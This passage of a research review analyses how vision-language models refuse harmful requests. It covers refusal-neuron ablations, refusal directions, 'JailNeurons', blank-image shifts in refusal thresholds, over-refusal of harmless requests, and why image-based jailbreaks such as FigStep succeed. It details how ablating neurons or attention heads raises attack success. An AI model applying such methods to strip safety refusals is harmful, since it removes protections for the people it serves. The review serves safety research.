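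They argue that sorting requests by whether the model refused them makes the probes detect refusal instead of harmful content. But every refused request in the data was harmful and every answered one was harmless, so the probes could still have relied on neurons that respond to harmful content.

The researchers then tested the effect of each of the 500 highest-ranked neurons by replacing its value on harmful requests with its average value on harmless ones. They measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would open with a stock refusal such as "I cannot", averaged over 250 requests. Setting the neuron to zero would have been simpler, but it can push a model into a state it never normally reaches.

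Almost any interference can shift this probability a little, so they did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate group and compared the results:

Z = (candidate's average effect − controls' average effect) ÷ standard deviation of the controls' effects

For example, if a candidate lowers the probability of refusal by 0.030, and the controls lower it by 0.002 on average with a standard deviation of 0.004, Z = 7. The researchers also corrected for testing hundreds of neurons, since some would otherwise pass by chance.

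A single search can miss backup neurons, which compensate only after others stop working (an effect known as self-repair). To find these backups, Li and colleagues held the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the whole search. Over three rounds, they found 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In Gemma-4-31B, they found 30 in the third round, about as many as in the second, so more backups probably remained.

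They searched for visual neurons in the same way, using 2,417 harmful pictures and as many harmless ones, each paired with the neutral query from VISAFE-EVAL. This search also included MLP outputs, so it had more candidates than the search for text neurons.

### Many text neurons and few visual ones

The search found 48 to 130 text neurons per model, or about one candidate in ten thousand. In the five models whose layers Li and colleagues plot, most of these neurons are in the MLP gates of the middle layers. Larger models did not have more of them.

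Each model had only 0 to 9 visual neurons. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking had none, but it refused just 5.7% of the pictures used in the search, so there was little refusal to explain. Gemma-4-31B also had none, although it refused more than 90% of those pictures.

The table shows how much the refusal rate on VISAFE-EVAL's requests and pictures changed, in percentage points, when the researchers ablated all of a model's text neurons or all of its visual neurons. The figures for typed requests are averages over the benchmark's eight image conditions.

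| Model | Text / visual neurons | Typed harmful request, text neurons ablated | Typed harmful request, visual neurons ablated | Harmful picture, text neurons ablated | Harmful picture, visual neurons ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 / 1 | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 / 4 | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 / 3 | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
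| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 / 1 | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 / 9 | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 / 8 | −40.0 | −1.4 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 / 5 | −43.1 | +0.6 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 / 9 | −48.9 | −0.8 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 / 0 | −26.7 | – | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 / 0 | −65.0 | – | +0.2 | – |

Ablating the text neurons lowered refusal by 43 points on average for typed requests and by 20 points when only the picture was harmful. It did not damage the models in general, as scores on a standard exam changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

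The effect varied widely between models. In four of the ten, the ablation lowered refusal of pictures about as much as refusal of typed requests, or more. The drop for typed requests also depended on the test, averaging 19 points on held-out requests from the collections used in the search and 10 points on a separate collection, Do-Not-Answer.

Harmful pictures therefore seem to trigger refusal partly through neurons that the researchers found using typed text. These neurons might respond to harm from any source, or they might help produce every kind of refusal, including when a model declines a task it can't do. Ablating them and then giving the model harmless but impossible tasks would help show which explanation is right. Harmful pictures must also trigger refusal in other ways, because the models still refused 46% of them on average after the ablation, down from 65%.

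Ablating the visual neurons lowered refusal by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the collection used to identify them. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating a single neuron caused the 40-point drop but had no such effect on the pictures in VISAFE-EVAL. Li and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to visual features that recur in the pictures used to find them, which is plausible because 82.5% of the harmful ones came from one source, BeaverTails-V. In Qwen3-VL-2B, ablating four visual neurons raised refusal of the new harmful pictures from 56% to 80%.

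### Does refusing pictures take fifty directions?

Li and colleagues also looked for the directions in the hidden state that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. They projected out different numbers of these directions at one layer and, for comparison, the same numbers of random directions. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate in percentage points, with refusals identified by stock phrases.

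| Directions removed | Typed harm, chosen directions | Typed harm, random directions | Pictured harm, chosen directions | Pictured harm, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

They conclude that about five directions capture refusal of harmful text, while refusal of harmful images is spread over at least 50. They say this difference remains after subtracting the effect of random directions, because the remaining effect for images grows from 22 points with five directions to 28 with 50.

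But removing a single direction already had an effect 25 points larger than removing a random one, and this gap stayed between 22 and 28 points however many directions the researchers removed. Most of the growth in the raw figures therefore seems to be disruption that removing any directions would cause. This suggests that, beyond this disruption, removing one direction has nearly as much effect as removing fifty.

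The result for typed text is also weak. Removing the chosen directions, in any number up to 100, never lowered refusal by more than 5 points beyond removing random ones. Ablating the text neurons in the same model lowered refusal of typed requests by 72 points, so the five directions evidently miss most of what those neurons do. One likely reason is that the researchers chose the directions that best separate harmful inputs from harmless ones, and Lee and colleagues found that such directions do not necessarily control refusal. The researchers also removed the directions at a single layer, rather than at every layer as Arditi and colleagues did, which may let later layers restore the refusal.

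Results from other models don't settle the question. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, removing five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points and removing fifty lowered it by 52, a much clearer case of refusal depending on few directions. But the model refused too few pictures to compare them with text. In three Qwen3-VL models, removing fifty directions instead of five increased the effect on pictures by 9, 15 and 35 points. Li and colleagues give no random control for these models, and random directions alone added 14 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

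### What the search may have missed

The searches found 48 to 130 text neurons and 0 to 9 visual ones, which may partly be because the models' refusals of pictures are easier to disrupt. Random directions lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal of pictures by up to 25 points but barely affected its refusal of typed requests. If replacing control neurons also had more variable effects on refusal of pictures, the controls' standard deviation would be larger, and a visual neuron would need a larger effect than a text neuron to pass the test. Comparing the controls' standard deviations in the two searches would show whether this happened.

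The test also measures only how an answer begins. A model might describe a picture before declining to help, and a neuron behind that decision could have little effect on the first word. Some of the text neurons may also control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. When Li and colleagues ablated the text neurons in Qwen3.5-9B, stock refusal phrases on Do-Not-Answer fell by 30.5 points, but refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by only 7.5. For harmful pictures, refusals as judged by GPT-4o fell by 33 points in the same model, so its text neurons affect more than wording.

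The researchers did not use rendered requests in either search. The most direct test of their view that printed words trigger the same refusal response as typed ones would be to ablate the text neurons when a rendered request comes with the neutral query, but they give no separate result for this.

They also examined only the language model, not the vision encoder or projector, and did not study which tokens its attention heads attend to. Other studies suggest that attention matters. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing 32 heads selected with linear probes made models more vulnerable to attack than zeroing 32 random heads. In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation* (2025), ablating five heads raised attack success on previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2-7B. The most important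 heads in that study were in early layers, well before the middle-layer gates that contain most of the text neurons.

Ablation can also miss heads that matter. According to *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), zeroing up to 20 safety-related heads in three text-only models changed at most one refusal, but changing what those heads attended to had a much larger effect.

### Two studies that report shared neurons

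Two other studies conclude that models use many of the same neurons to refuse harm in text and images. They have several authors in common and use the same method, so they are not fully independent. Both rank neurons by

importance = size of the neuron's average value × length of the vector it adds to the hidden state

and take the top 3% in each layer for harmful inputs. They then discard any neurons that are also in the top 3% for ordinary inputs.

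*SafeNexus* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied this to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5, which accept audio as well as text and images. The models were tested on harmful requests combining text and images. Ablating the neurons found with images raised attack success by 29.4 points in Qwen2.5-Omni and 17.7 in VITA. Ablating only those that also appeared in the text and audio searches raised it by 22.4 and 16.8 points. Ablating random neurons changed it by less than 4 points. Most of the effect of ablating the image neurons therefore came from neurons that all three searches found.

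In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) compared requests whose harm was mainly in the image with requests whose harm was mainly in the text. (They are not the group that swapped visual tokens between images.) They used Qwen3-VL-8B, which Li and colleagues also tested. Within each of ten languages, the safety neurons for the two kinds of request overlapped by about 70% to 80%. Ablating these neurons raised attack success from 30.7% to 51.2% for harm in images and from 19.6% to 58.4% for harm in text. Ablating random neurons instead gave rates of 26.1% for images and 20.7% for text.

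The overlap is poor evidence of a shared response to harm. When searching for neurons, both groups added a typed instruction to the harmful inputs but not to the harmless ones. It told the model that the content was harmful and that it should refuse. The same neurons could therefore appear in both searches because they respond to this instruction. Yu and colleagues explain that they needed the instruction to activate the neurons involved in refusal, since attacks often fail to trigger it. They left the instruction out of the harmless inputs because it would have activated the same neurons there, but including it could have separated a response to the instruction from a response to harm.

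The ablations are better evidence, because they show that the neurons affect how models answer harmful requests. Shi and colleagues also trained the neurons they had selected, and the success rate of attacks with harmful content in images fell from 30.7% to 6.2%. But training the same number of random neurons lowered it to 7.7%, so this result is weak evidence of which neurons normally produce refusal.

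These findings conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they appear to. Li and colleagues required each neuron to have a measurable effect alone, whereas the other two groups ablated much larger sets without testing neurons individually. A large set can have an effect even if no single neuron in it does. All three studies also suggest that some neurons involved in refusing harmful typed requests help models refuse harmful images.

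### JailNeurons

Li and colleagues confirmed a neuron only if replacing it made refusal less likely, so they could not have found neurons that suppress refusal. Gan, Li and colleagues searched for such neurons, which they call JailNeurons, in *From "Sure" to "Sorry"* (2026). They started with attacks that had succeeded on four models of about 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a mask that removed as little of the hidden state as possible while making the model begin its answer with "Sorry". JailNeurons are the entries of the hidden state that the mask removes, usually less than 2% of the total.

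Removing one layer's JailNeurons raised the probability of "Sorry" from almost zero to about 0.20 in Janus-Pro and to between 0.26 and 0.46 in LLaVA-1.5. Removing random entries, even five times as many, never raised it above 0.005. But this comparison is too easy to pass, because the researchers trained the mask to produce that word. A mask trained to produce some other word would probably beat random entries too. A more informative test would check whether removing JailNeurons also makes the model say "Sorry" to harmless requests.

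About 96% to 98% of the JailNeurons found with FigStep's rendered requests were also found with JailBreak-V, a mixed collection of attacks, partly because JailBreak-V includes FigStep attacks. For adversarial images, the overlap with JailBreak-V was only 30% to 40%, as we might expect if pixel changes and printed words act through different parts of the model. But removing JailNeurons that appeared for only one of these two kinds of attack raised the probability of "Sorry" for both, so the sets may have similar effects despite sharing few neurons.

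Gan and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. Safety training on FigStep reduced the share of JailNeurons from 1.2–1.8% per layer to 0.5–0.9%, while training on an unrelated task with screenshots left it about the same. Safety training may have weakened the features that suppress refusal, or the trained model may already have been closer to saying "Sorry", so the mask had less to remove.

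## Does an empty image change refusal?

Studies that compare a typed request with the same request printed in an image often add an image as well as changing the form of the words. To measure the effect of adding an image alone, Zhang and colleagues attached a plain white canvas to typed requests that never mention a picture.

The study covered 17 open models from nine families. Five have an optional reasoning mode, and counting each mode separately gives 22 settings. Each setting was given 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about inventing an online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful ones. Both sets come from OR-Bench, a public collection for studying excessive refusal. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or an answer.

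The blank image clearly changed how readily the model refused in 17 of the 22 settings, with refusal becoming more likely in 10 and less likely in 7. A second judge agreed with the first on 95.3% of the answers. In all 16 settings with a clear change under both judges, the change was in the same direction.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory gives separate measures of a model's refusal threshold and how well it tells harmful requests from harmless ones. In the theory, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the evidence is how risky a request seems, and the report is a refusal. Harmful requests seem riskier than harmless ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so no threshold separates them perfectly.

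Let H be the share of harmful requests the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two groups. The criterion c is the position of the refusal threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a lower c means more refusals. Zhang and colleagues reverse the sign when they report a change in c, so a positive threshold shift means the model became stricter.

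In Qwen3-VL-2B, the blank image raised refusal of harmless requests from 40.0% to 74.1% and of harmful ones from 90.1% to 96.8%. After a small correction that keeps rates of 0% or 100% from giving infinite values, the text-only rates become z(H) = 1.28 and z(F) = −0.25. With the image they become 1.84 and 0.64. So

c, text only = −½ (1.28 − 0.25) = −0.515

c, blank image = −½ (1.84 + 0.64) = −1.24

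The threshold shift is the difference, +0.73, so the image made this model stricter. Sensitivity fell from 1.53 to about 1.20, so the model also became somewhat worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The table shows nine of the 22 settings, with refusal rates in percent.

| Setting | Threshold shift | Change in sensitivity | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
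| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | +0.76 | −0.14 | 71.0 → 89.2 | 5.8 → 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.73 | −0.34 | 90.1 → 96.8 | 40.0 → 74.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | +0.52 | −0.47 | 96.9 → 98.5 | 50.3 → 77.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +0.48 | +0.14 | 87.2 → 95.4 | 56.8 → 71.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | −0.11 (not clear) | +0.09 | 99.2 → 99.1 | 87.4 → 83.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.29 | −0.75 | 48.2 → 23.8 | 3.6 → 4.2 |
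| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | −0.54 | +0.11 | 97.5 → 93.4 | 50.8 → 27.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −0.85 | +0.01 | 61.8 → 29.3 | 20.9 → 4.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | −0.95 | +0.36 | 90.7 → 71.0 | 22.9 → 3.0 |

In all 14 settings where the image clearly changed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, the two rates moved in the same direction. We would expect this if the image shifted the threshold for refusing. Pixtral-12B is an exception, even though it is labeled "looser". Its refusal of harmful requests halved while its refusal of harmless ones hardly changed, so the image mostly reduced its ability to tell the two apart.

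These effects are large for a blank image. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same measures to typed requests under different system prompts. The average criterion was 0.30 under prompts that prioritized refusing and 0.55 under prompts that prioritized answering, a difference of 0.25. The blank image moved the criterion by 0.42 on average, ignoring direction. This comparison is rough because the models and requests differ. The system prompts also moved the criterion in the same direction for all 13 models Gupta and Tanwisuth tested, whereas the direction of the image's effect depends on the model.

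The earlier paper *Reimagining Safety Alignment with An Image* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found that the effect of an empty image depends on the model. It reports that a white image reduced InternVL2.5-4B's refusal of harmless OR-Bench requests from 51.8% to 12.1%, and its refusal of handwritten jailbreak prompts from 89.6% to 74.5%. In LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral, refusal of harmless requests fell from 14.8% to 10.5%, but refusal of jailbreak prompts rose from 36.7% to 45.3%.

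The white image appeared to improve that model's sensitivity, but Xia and colleagues counted a jailbreak prompt as refused whenever the answer contained nothing harmful, so a confused answer would also count as a refusal. Some of the prompts also contained strings that an optimiser had tuned for text-only input, and adding an image could easily stop those strings from working.

### Is it the image or the extra length?

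A blank image adds hundreds or thousands of tokens to the input, so Zhang and colleagues varied the image's content, its size, and whether the added tokens came from an image.

Photographs had nearly the same effect as the blank image. Across the 22 settings, the shift from the blank image correlated at 0.97 with the shift from one everyday photograph and at 0.93 with the shift from a rotating set of 20 photographs. There were exceptions, such as Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct, which shifted by +0.64 with the blank image but only +0.12 with the 20 photographs.

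The size of the empty image made little difference. In 15 settings with a clear shift in refusal, using a smaller image, a larger image or four small images never reversed the direction of the shift. The smallest image usually had at least 77% of the standard image's effect, though in Qwen3-VL it took up only 194 tokens instead of 770.

Neutral filler text with as many tokens as the image did not reproduce the shift in 11 of these 15 settings. In nine it moved the threshold much less, and in two it moved it the other way. In the other four, which are MiMo-VL-7B-RL without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B, and both modes of InternVL3.5-8B, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more, so length could be the cause. For now we group Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3-VL-32B with these four, because a cruder filler test moved both further than the image did. We can therefore attribute 11 of the 17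 clear shifts to the presence of an image. The filler was itself a strange input, a neutral passage repeated many times, so length may not be the whole explanation even where the filler's effect matched the image's.

Yin and colleagues provide independent evidence that the presence of an image matters more than its content. For every model and layer they examined, they compared the average change in hidden state caused by harmless images with the change caused by images used in attacks. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.75 to 0.99. Some similarity is unavoidable because both changes start from the same text-only hidden state. If the text-only, harmless-image and attack-image states were equally far from one another, the cosine similarity would be 0.5, which is well below the measured values.

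### Why some models become stricter

Zhang and colleagues do not explain the direction of the shift. Two pairs of models in their data suggest that it comes from training rather than from how a model joins vision to language. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking share a design, but with a blank image Instruct became stricter and Thinking became looser by almost the same amount. The two LLaVA-1.5 models also share a design, but only the Mixed version's training included VLGuard's safety examples with images. It became stricter with a blank image, while the Clean version became much looser.

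*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that training on the VLGuard dataset could teach a model to treat images in general as a reason to refuse. All of VLGuard's inputs include an image, and most of its example answers to unsafe inputs are short refusals that begin "I'm sorry". After training on VLGuard, Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6% of a set of safe instructions without an image, 32.6% with a relevant safe picture and 42.2% with a white image. InternVL2.5-8B's refusal rate rose less, from 38.0% to 48.7% with the white image.

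Ding and colleagues did not report the same comparison before training, so their figures don't show how much of the gap the training caused. The LLaVA pair provides some of the missing evidence. Still, the training can't be the only cause, since safety training could also teach a model to refuse typed requests but cover requests with images less well, which would make the model refuse less often when an image appears.

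Some of the additional refusals may have little to do with safety. A model that receives a blank image with an unrelated question might reply that it can't help with the image, and the judge counted indirect refusals as well as direct ones. Li and colleagues found that adding a blank image raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on ordinary questions from 6.1% to 15.3%, even though these questions were chosen because models nearly always answer them.

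### Four tests inside the models

Zhang and colleagues next looked for where in the computation the image has its effect. Their first test needs no access to the model's internals. In 19 settings, they placed the image after the request, where it can't affect how the model processes the request's words. The threshold still shifted clearly in 14 of them, so the image must act on the formatting tokens that follow it or on the answer itself.

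The second test was attention knockout, which stopped every later position from attending to the image's tokens. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests each model refused. Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Kimi-VL received 100 requests each, and the other models received 659 each.

| Model | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | 42.6 | 19.9 | 52.7 |
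| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 20.0 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | 54.3 | 67.8 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46 | 82 | 55 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | 10 | 26 | 17 |

Blocking moved refusal back towards the text-only rate in every model, although in Kimi-VL the change was too small to be sure of with 100 requests. In Qwen3-VL-8B, blocking mainly affected requests that the model had refused only when the image was present. With blocking, the model answered 27 of these 37 requests, but only 3 of the 45 that it had refused with or without the image.

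In MiMo-VL the block overshot by 10 points, and in Qwen3-VL-8B it left 9 points of the increase. Both models received the image after the request, so with every later position blocked, nothing in the image could reach the answer, and both discrepancies must be side effects of the method. The two LLaVA models received the image first, so their results don't show whether it acted on the request or only on the final decision.

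The researchers blocked a quarter of Qwen3-VL-8B's layers at a time and found that the effect is spread over the first 27 of its 36 layers, or about 75% of its depth. Blocking layers 0–8, 9–17 and 18–26 lowered refusal by 10, 10 and 15 points, while blocking the last nine layers made no clear difference.

Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, found a similar sequence with activation patching. They asked models to judge whether a request was safe given a picture. The evidence for the verdict was first at the picture or word that made the request safe or unsafe, then at the text after it, and finally at the last input token. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, it moved to the last token at layer 45 of 64, or 70% depth. Giving a yes-or-no verdict is a different task from refusing, and in their inputs the picture came before the request, but both studies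 located the decision at the end of the input.

In the third test, Zhang and colleagues measured a refusal signal at the last input token, using the direction that separates refused from answered text-only requests. They worked out how this signal relates to refusal without an image, then used that relation to predict how the image would affect refusal of harmless requests.

| Model | Observed change in refusal | Change predicted from the signal |
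|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 points | +15.4 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning off | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct | +19.0 | −2.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |

In the first three models, the signal moved in the same direction as the refusal rate before the model wrote anything. In the last two, it hardly moved, although the refusal rate rose substantially. Those models may refuse through another direction, or their new "refusals" may partly be the confused replies described above. The prediction for MiMo-VL is more than twice the observed change, so the relation between signal and refusal found on typed text evidently doesn't hold exactly for inputs with images. We would expect this if images add their own component along the refusal direction, as D'Incà and colleagues found in other models.

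The fourth test changed the hidden state directly, in Qwen3-VL-8B only. The researchers calculated the average change that the blank image makes at the last input token at layer 18 of 36. Adding this vector to requests without an image raised refusals from 44 to 65 out of 100. Subtracting it from requests with the blank image lowered them from 81 to 64. Random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. The blank image had raised refusals by 37, so the vector accounted for about half of that increase, whether it was added or subtracted.

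Half is a reasonable result for changing one position at one layer. The knockout test showed that attention to the image in layers 18–26 also matters, and the answer's own tokens can attend to the image too. The main limit is that the test used only harmless requests, 100 in total. The model already refused 97 of 100 harmful requests without an image, so the test couldn't show whether the same vector would make the model stricter with them.

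### Does the query or the image govern refusal?

Li and colleagues had earlier compared blank images with no image and concluded instead that "whether a VLM refuses depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote this sentence and call it incorrect. But Li and colleagues limit the claim in their paper to the requests they selected, and they repeat this restriction when they list their limitations.

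The study kept only harmful requests that most of its models already refused, so the average refusal rate started at 92.6%. Its harmless questions were ordinary ones that models almost always answer. Both groups were far from the refusal threshold, so even a large shift would change few answers. A shift of 0.5 raises a refusal rate of 50% to 69%, but it raises 97% only to 99% and 2% only to 6%.

We can check this by applying the signal detection formulas to the refusal rates that Li and colleagues published. The table covers the models that both groups tested, with reasoning off.

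| Model | Harmful requests, Li and colleagues | Ordinary questions, Li and colleagues | Shift calculated from these rates | Shift, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 → 95.6 | 6.1 → 15.3 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 → 98.5 | 2.0 → 5.3 | +0.36 | +0.52 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 → 97.0 | 1.1 → 0.9 | −0.10 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 2.4 → 3.1 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
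| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 → 91.2 | 3.0 → 3.3 | about 0 | −0.26 |

For the two smaller Qwen3-VL models, the studies agree well once the rates are on the same scale. An increase of 1.5 points in one study and 27 points in the other can reflect much the same shift in the threshold. Gemma-4-31B, which only Li and colleagues tested, has a calculated shift of +0.47. Li and colleagues noticed the pattern in Qwen3-VL-2B and suggested that visual tokens switch the model into a stricter mode. The small shifts in the table are unreliable, because at rates this extreme a few requests can change the result.

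So the selection of requests explains most of the disagreement about models that become stricter. It can't explain why Li and colleagues saw so few models become looser, since a refusal rate of 92.6% has plenty of room to fall. The choice of models explains much of that, because Zhang and colleagues found their six largest decreases in models that Li and colleagues did not test. The studies do differ on InternVL3.5-8B, the one looser setting they have in common, where refusal of harmful requests fell by 5.8 points in one study and 1.1 in the other.

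The new data also support the word "primarily" more than Zhang and colleagues allow. In their text-only results, refusal rates averaged 36% for harmless requests and 86% for harmful ones across settings, a gap of about 50 points due to the query. Adding a blank image changed refusal rates by an average of 12 points for harmless requests and 9 for harmful ones. The query still matters more in most models, but for requests near the threshold, the image can determine whether the model refuses. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the image's 34-point effect on harmless requests was not much smaller than the query's effect.

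### What this means for studies of image-borne instructions

Comparing a typed request without an image to a rendered one mixes the effect of the printed words with the effect of having any image at all. Adding a blank image of the same size to the typed request controls for this, and the measured drop in refusals can shrink or grow as a result. In Li and colleagues' data, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 11.9 points fewer rendered requests than typed ones, but only 6.4 points fewer when the typed requests came with a blank image. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the drop grows from 13.3 to 23.3 points, because the blank image made the model refuse more typed requests. Averaged over all ten models, the blank image made almost no difference to refusal (92.5% against 92.6%), since increases in some models cancelled decreases in others.

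Some published gaps in compliance between typed requests and those rendered as images may come largely from the presence of an image. Yousaf and colleagues found that MiMo-VL-7B-RL, when given a warning to refuse, complied with 2% of typed FigStep requests and 21% of rendered ones. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a blank image lowered the same model's refusal rate for harmful requests by 20 to 24 percentage points. The two studies used different requests and prompts, so the printed words may still have had an effect, but the first experiment would need a blank-image condition to show it.

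Tests of optimised images also need the unoptimised image as a control. Xia and colleagues optimised a white image to make LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral safer, and the model's refusal rate on jailbreak prompts rose from 36.7% to 62.2%. The plain white image alone raised it to 45.3%, about a third of the gain.

The same problem affects measurements inside models. A probe or direction calculated by comparing typed requests with rendered ones can detect whether an image is present and miss the text in it. Steinberg and Gal avoided this by comparing each photograph with a copy that had its text painted over, so both inputs contained an image. For refusal, the equivalent control would be a typed request with a blank image that has the same position and number of tokens as the rendered request's image.

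Removing an image can affect a model differently from replacing it with a blank one, so one test can't substitute for the other. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues tried both on safety questions that depended on pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-32B judged 23 of 57 pairs correctly with no image and 17 with a gray one, while InternVL3-8B judged 16 correctly with no image and 23 with a gray one.

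## Do images hide harm, delay its recognition or block refusal?

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why a model answers a harmful request that includes an image when it would refuse the same request as typed text. The image may keep the model from recognising the harm. It may delay recognition until too few layers remain to act on it. Or the model may recognise the harm and still not refuse. These explanations imply different hidden states for the harmful requests that a model answers.

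| Explanation | What these hidden states should resemble | What should restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised harm | Harmless requests, at every layer | Moving them towards typed harmful requests |
| Late recognition | Harmless requests in early layers, harmful ones in late layers | Making late-layer information available earlier |
| Blocked refusal | Neither harmless requests nor refused ones | Changing only what separates answered requests from refused ones |

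The studies behind these explanations mostly use different kinds of request. In some, the typed words are harmful by themselves, as when a user types "How do I forge a cheque?" and attaches a picture of a cheque. In others, the harm is only in the image, as when a user types "How do I do this?" beside a picture of a forger at work. The evidence that models fail to recognise harm comes mainly from requests with the harm in the image, and the evidence that images block refusal comes mainly from requests with the harm in the typed words.

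### Do images make harmful requests look safe?

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B to tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. They used 160 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, with the harm only in the images, and 160 ordinary requests from LLaVA's training data. Each request appeared in three forms, with a picture, with printed words, and with both. They made a text version of each input by replacing the image with a caption that the model wrote.

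A probe trained and tested on the captioned inputs was about 90% accurate in the middle layers, while one trained and tested on the inputs with images was only about 65% accurate. When Zou and colleagues applied the caption-trained probe to the inputs with images, it labelled about 95% of the harmless inputs and about 70% of the harmful ones as safe.

The fall to 65% accuracy suggests that images make harmful and harmless inputs harder to tell apart, as well as moving them towards "safe". If images only moved every input equally far, a probe trained on images could learn the new boundary and would be as accurate as before.

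To measure the movement, the researchers computed a safety direction, the average hidden state of the harmless captioned inputs minus that of the harmful ones. They compared it with the average change in hidden state from caption to image. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Even a blank image moved hidden states towards "safe". But blank images make some other models refuse more, so this can't be a general effect of images.

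Their method, ShiftDC, removes this movement. With u as the safety direction scaled to length 1, it computes

h_new = h_image − [(h_image − h_caption) · u] u

This puts the input with the image at the same position along u as its captioned version and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. For requests about illegal activities, attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B was 10.2% with typed questions, 25.1% with generated pictures and 70.3% with printed key words. ShiftDC lowered it to 6.2% for the pictures and 6.4% for the printed words. Scores on ordinary questions about images hardly changed.

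However, an older defence that replaces the image with a caption did about as well, at 6.6% and 6.0%. ShiftDC may therefore work mainly because the model has already put the harmful content into words. These results are good evidence that the model recognises harm more readily in text, but weaker evidence that movement along this one direction causes the failure.

The hidden states of harmful and harmless inputs overlap less in newer models. In *SafeSteer*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2026) plotted the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B for 200 harmful and 200 harmless inputs. The two groups were clearly separate, but inputs with a harmful picture lay closer to the harmless cluster than typed harmful requests with a blank image did.

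The clear separation may be partly due to the choice of inputs. All the harmful ones concerned illegal activities and came from MM-SafetyBench, while the harmless ones came from MM-Vet, a general test of questions about images. The groups therefore differed in topic and format as well as harm. Zou and colleagues used the same three formats for both of their groups, so their probes are less likely to have separated the groups by format.

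The finding that harmful inputs with images lie closer to the harmless cluster is also uncertain. The typed words differed between the two kinds of harmful input, so the neutral wording beside the images could explain some of the closeness. The plots also use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data on a page and keeps near neighbours together but can distort the distances between groups.

Zeng and colleagues built a steering vector by subtracting the average hidden state for harmful text from the average for harmful pictures. If harmful pictures escape refusal because they look too harmless, subtracting this vector should help, because that moves their hidden states towards those for harmful text, but the published formula adds it. Using the vector without the rest of their method lowered attack success with harmful pictures in Qwen2.5-VL from 23.0% to 4.1%. Either the formula has a sign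 error, or the vector works for a different reason than the one they give.

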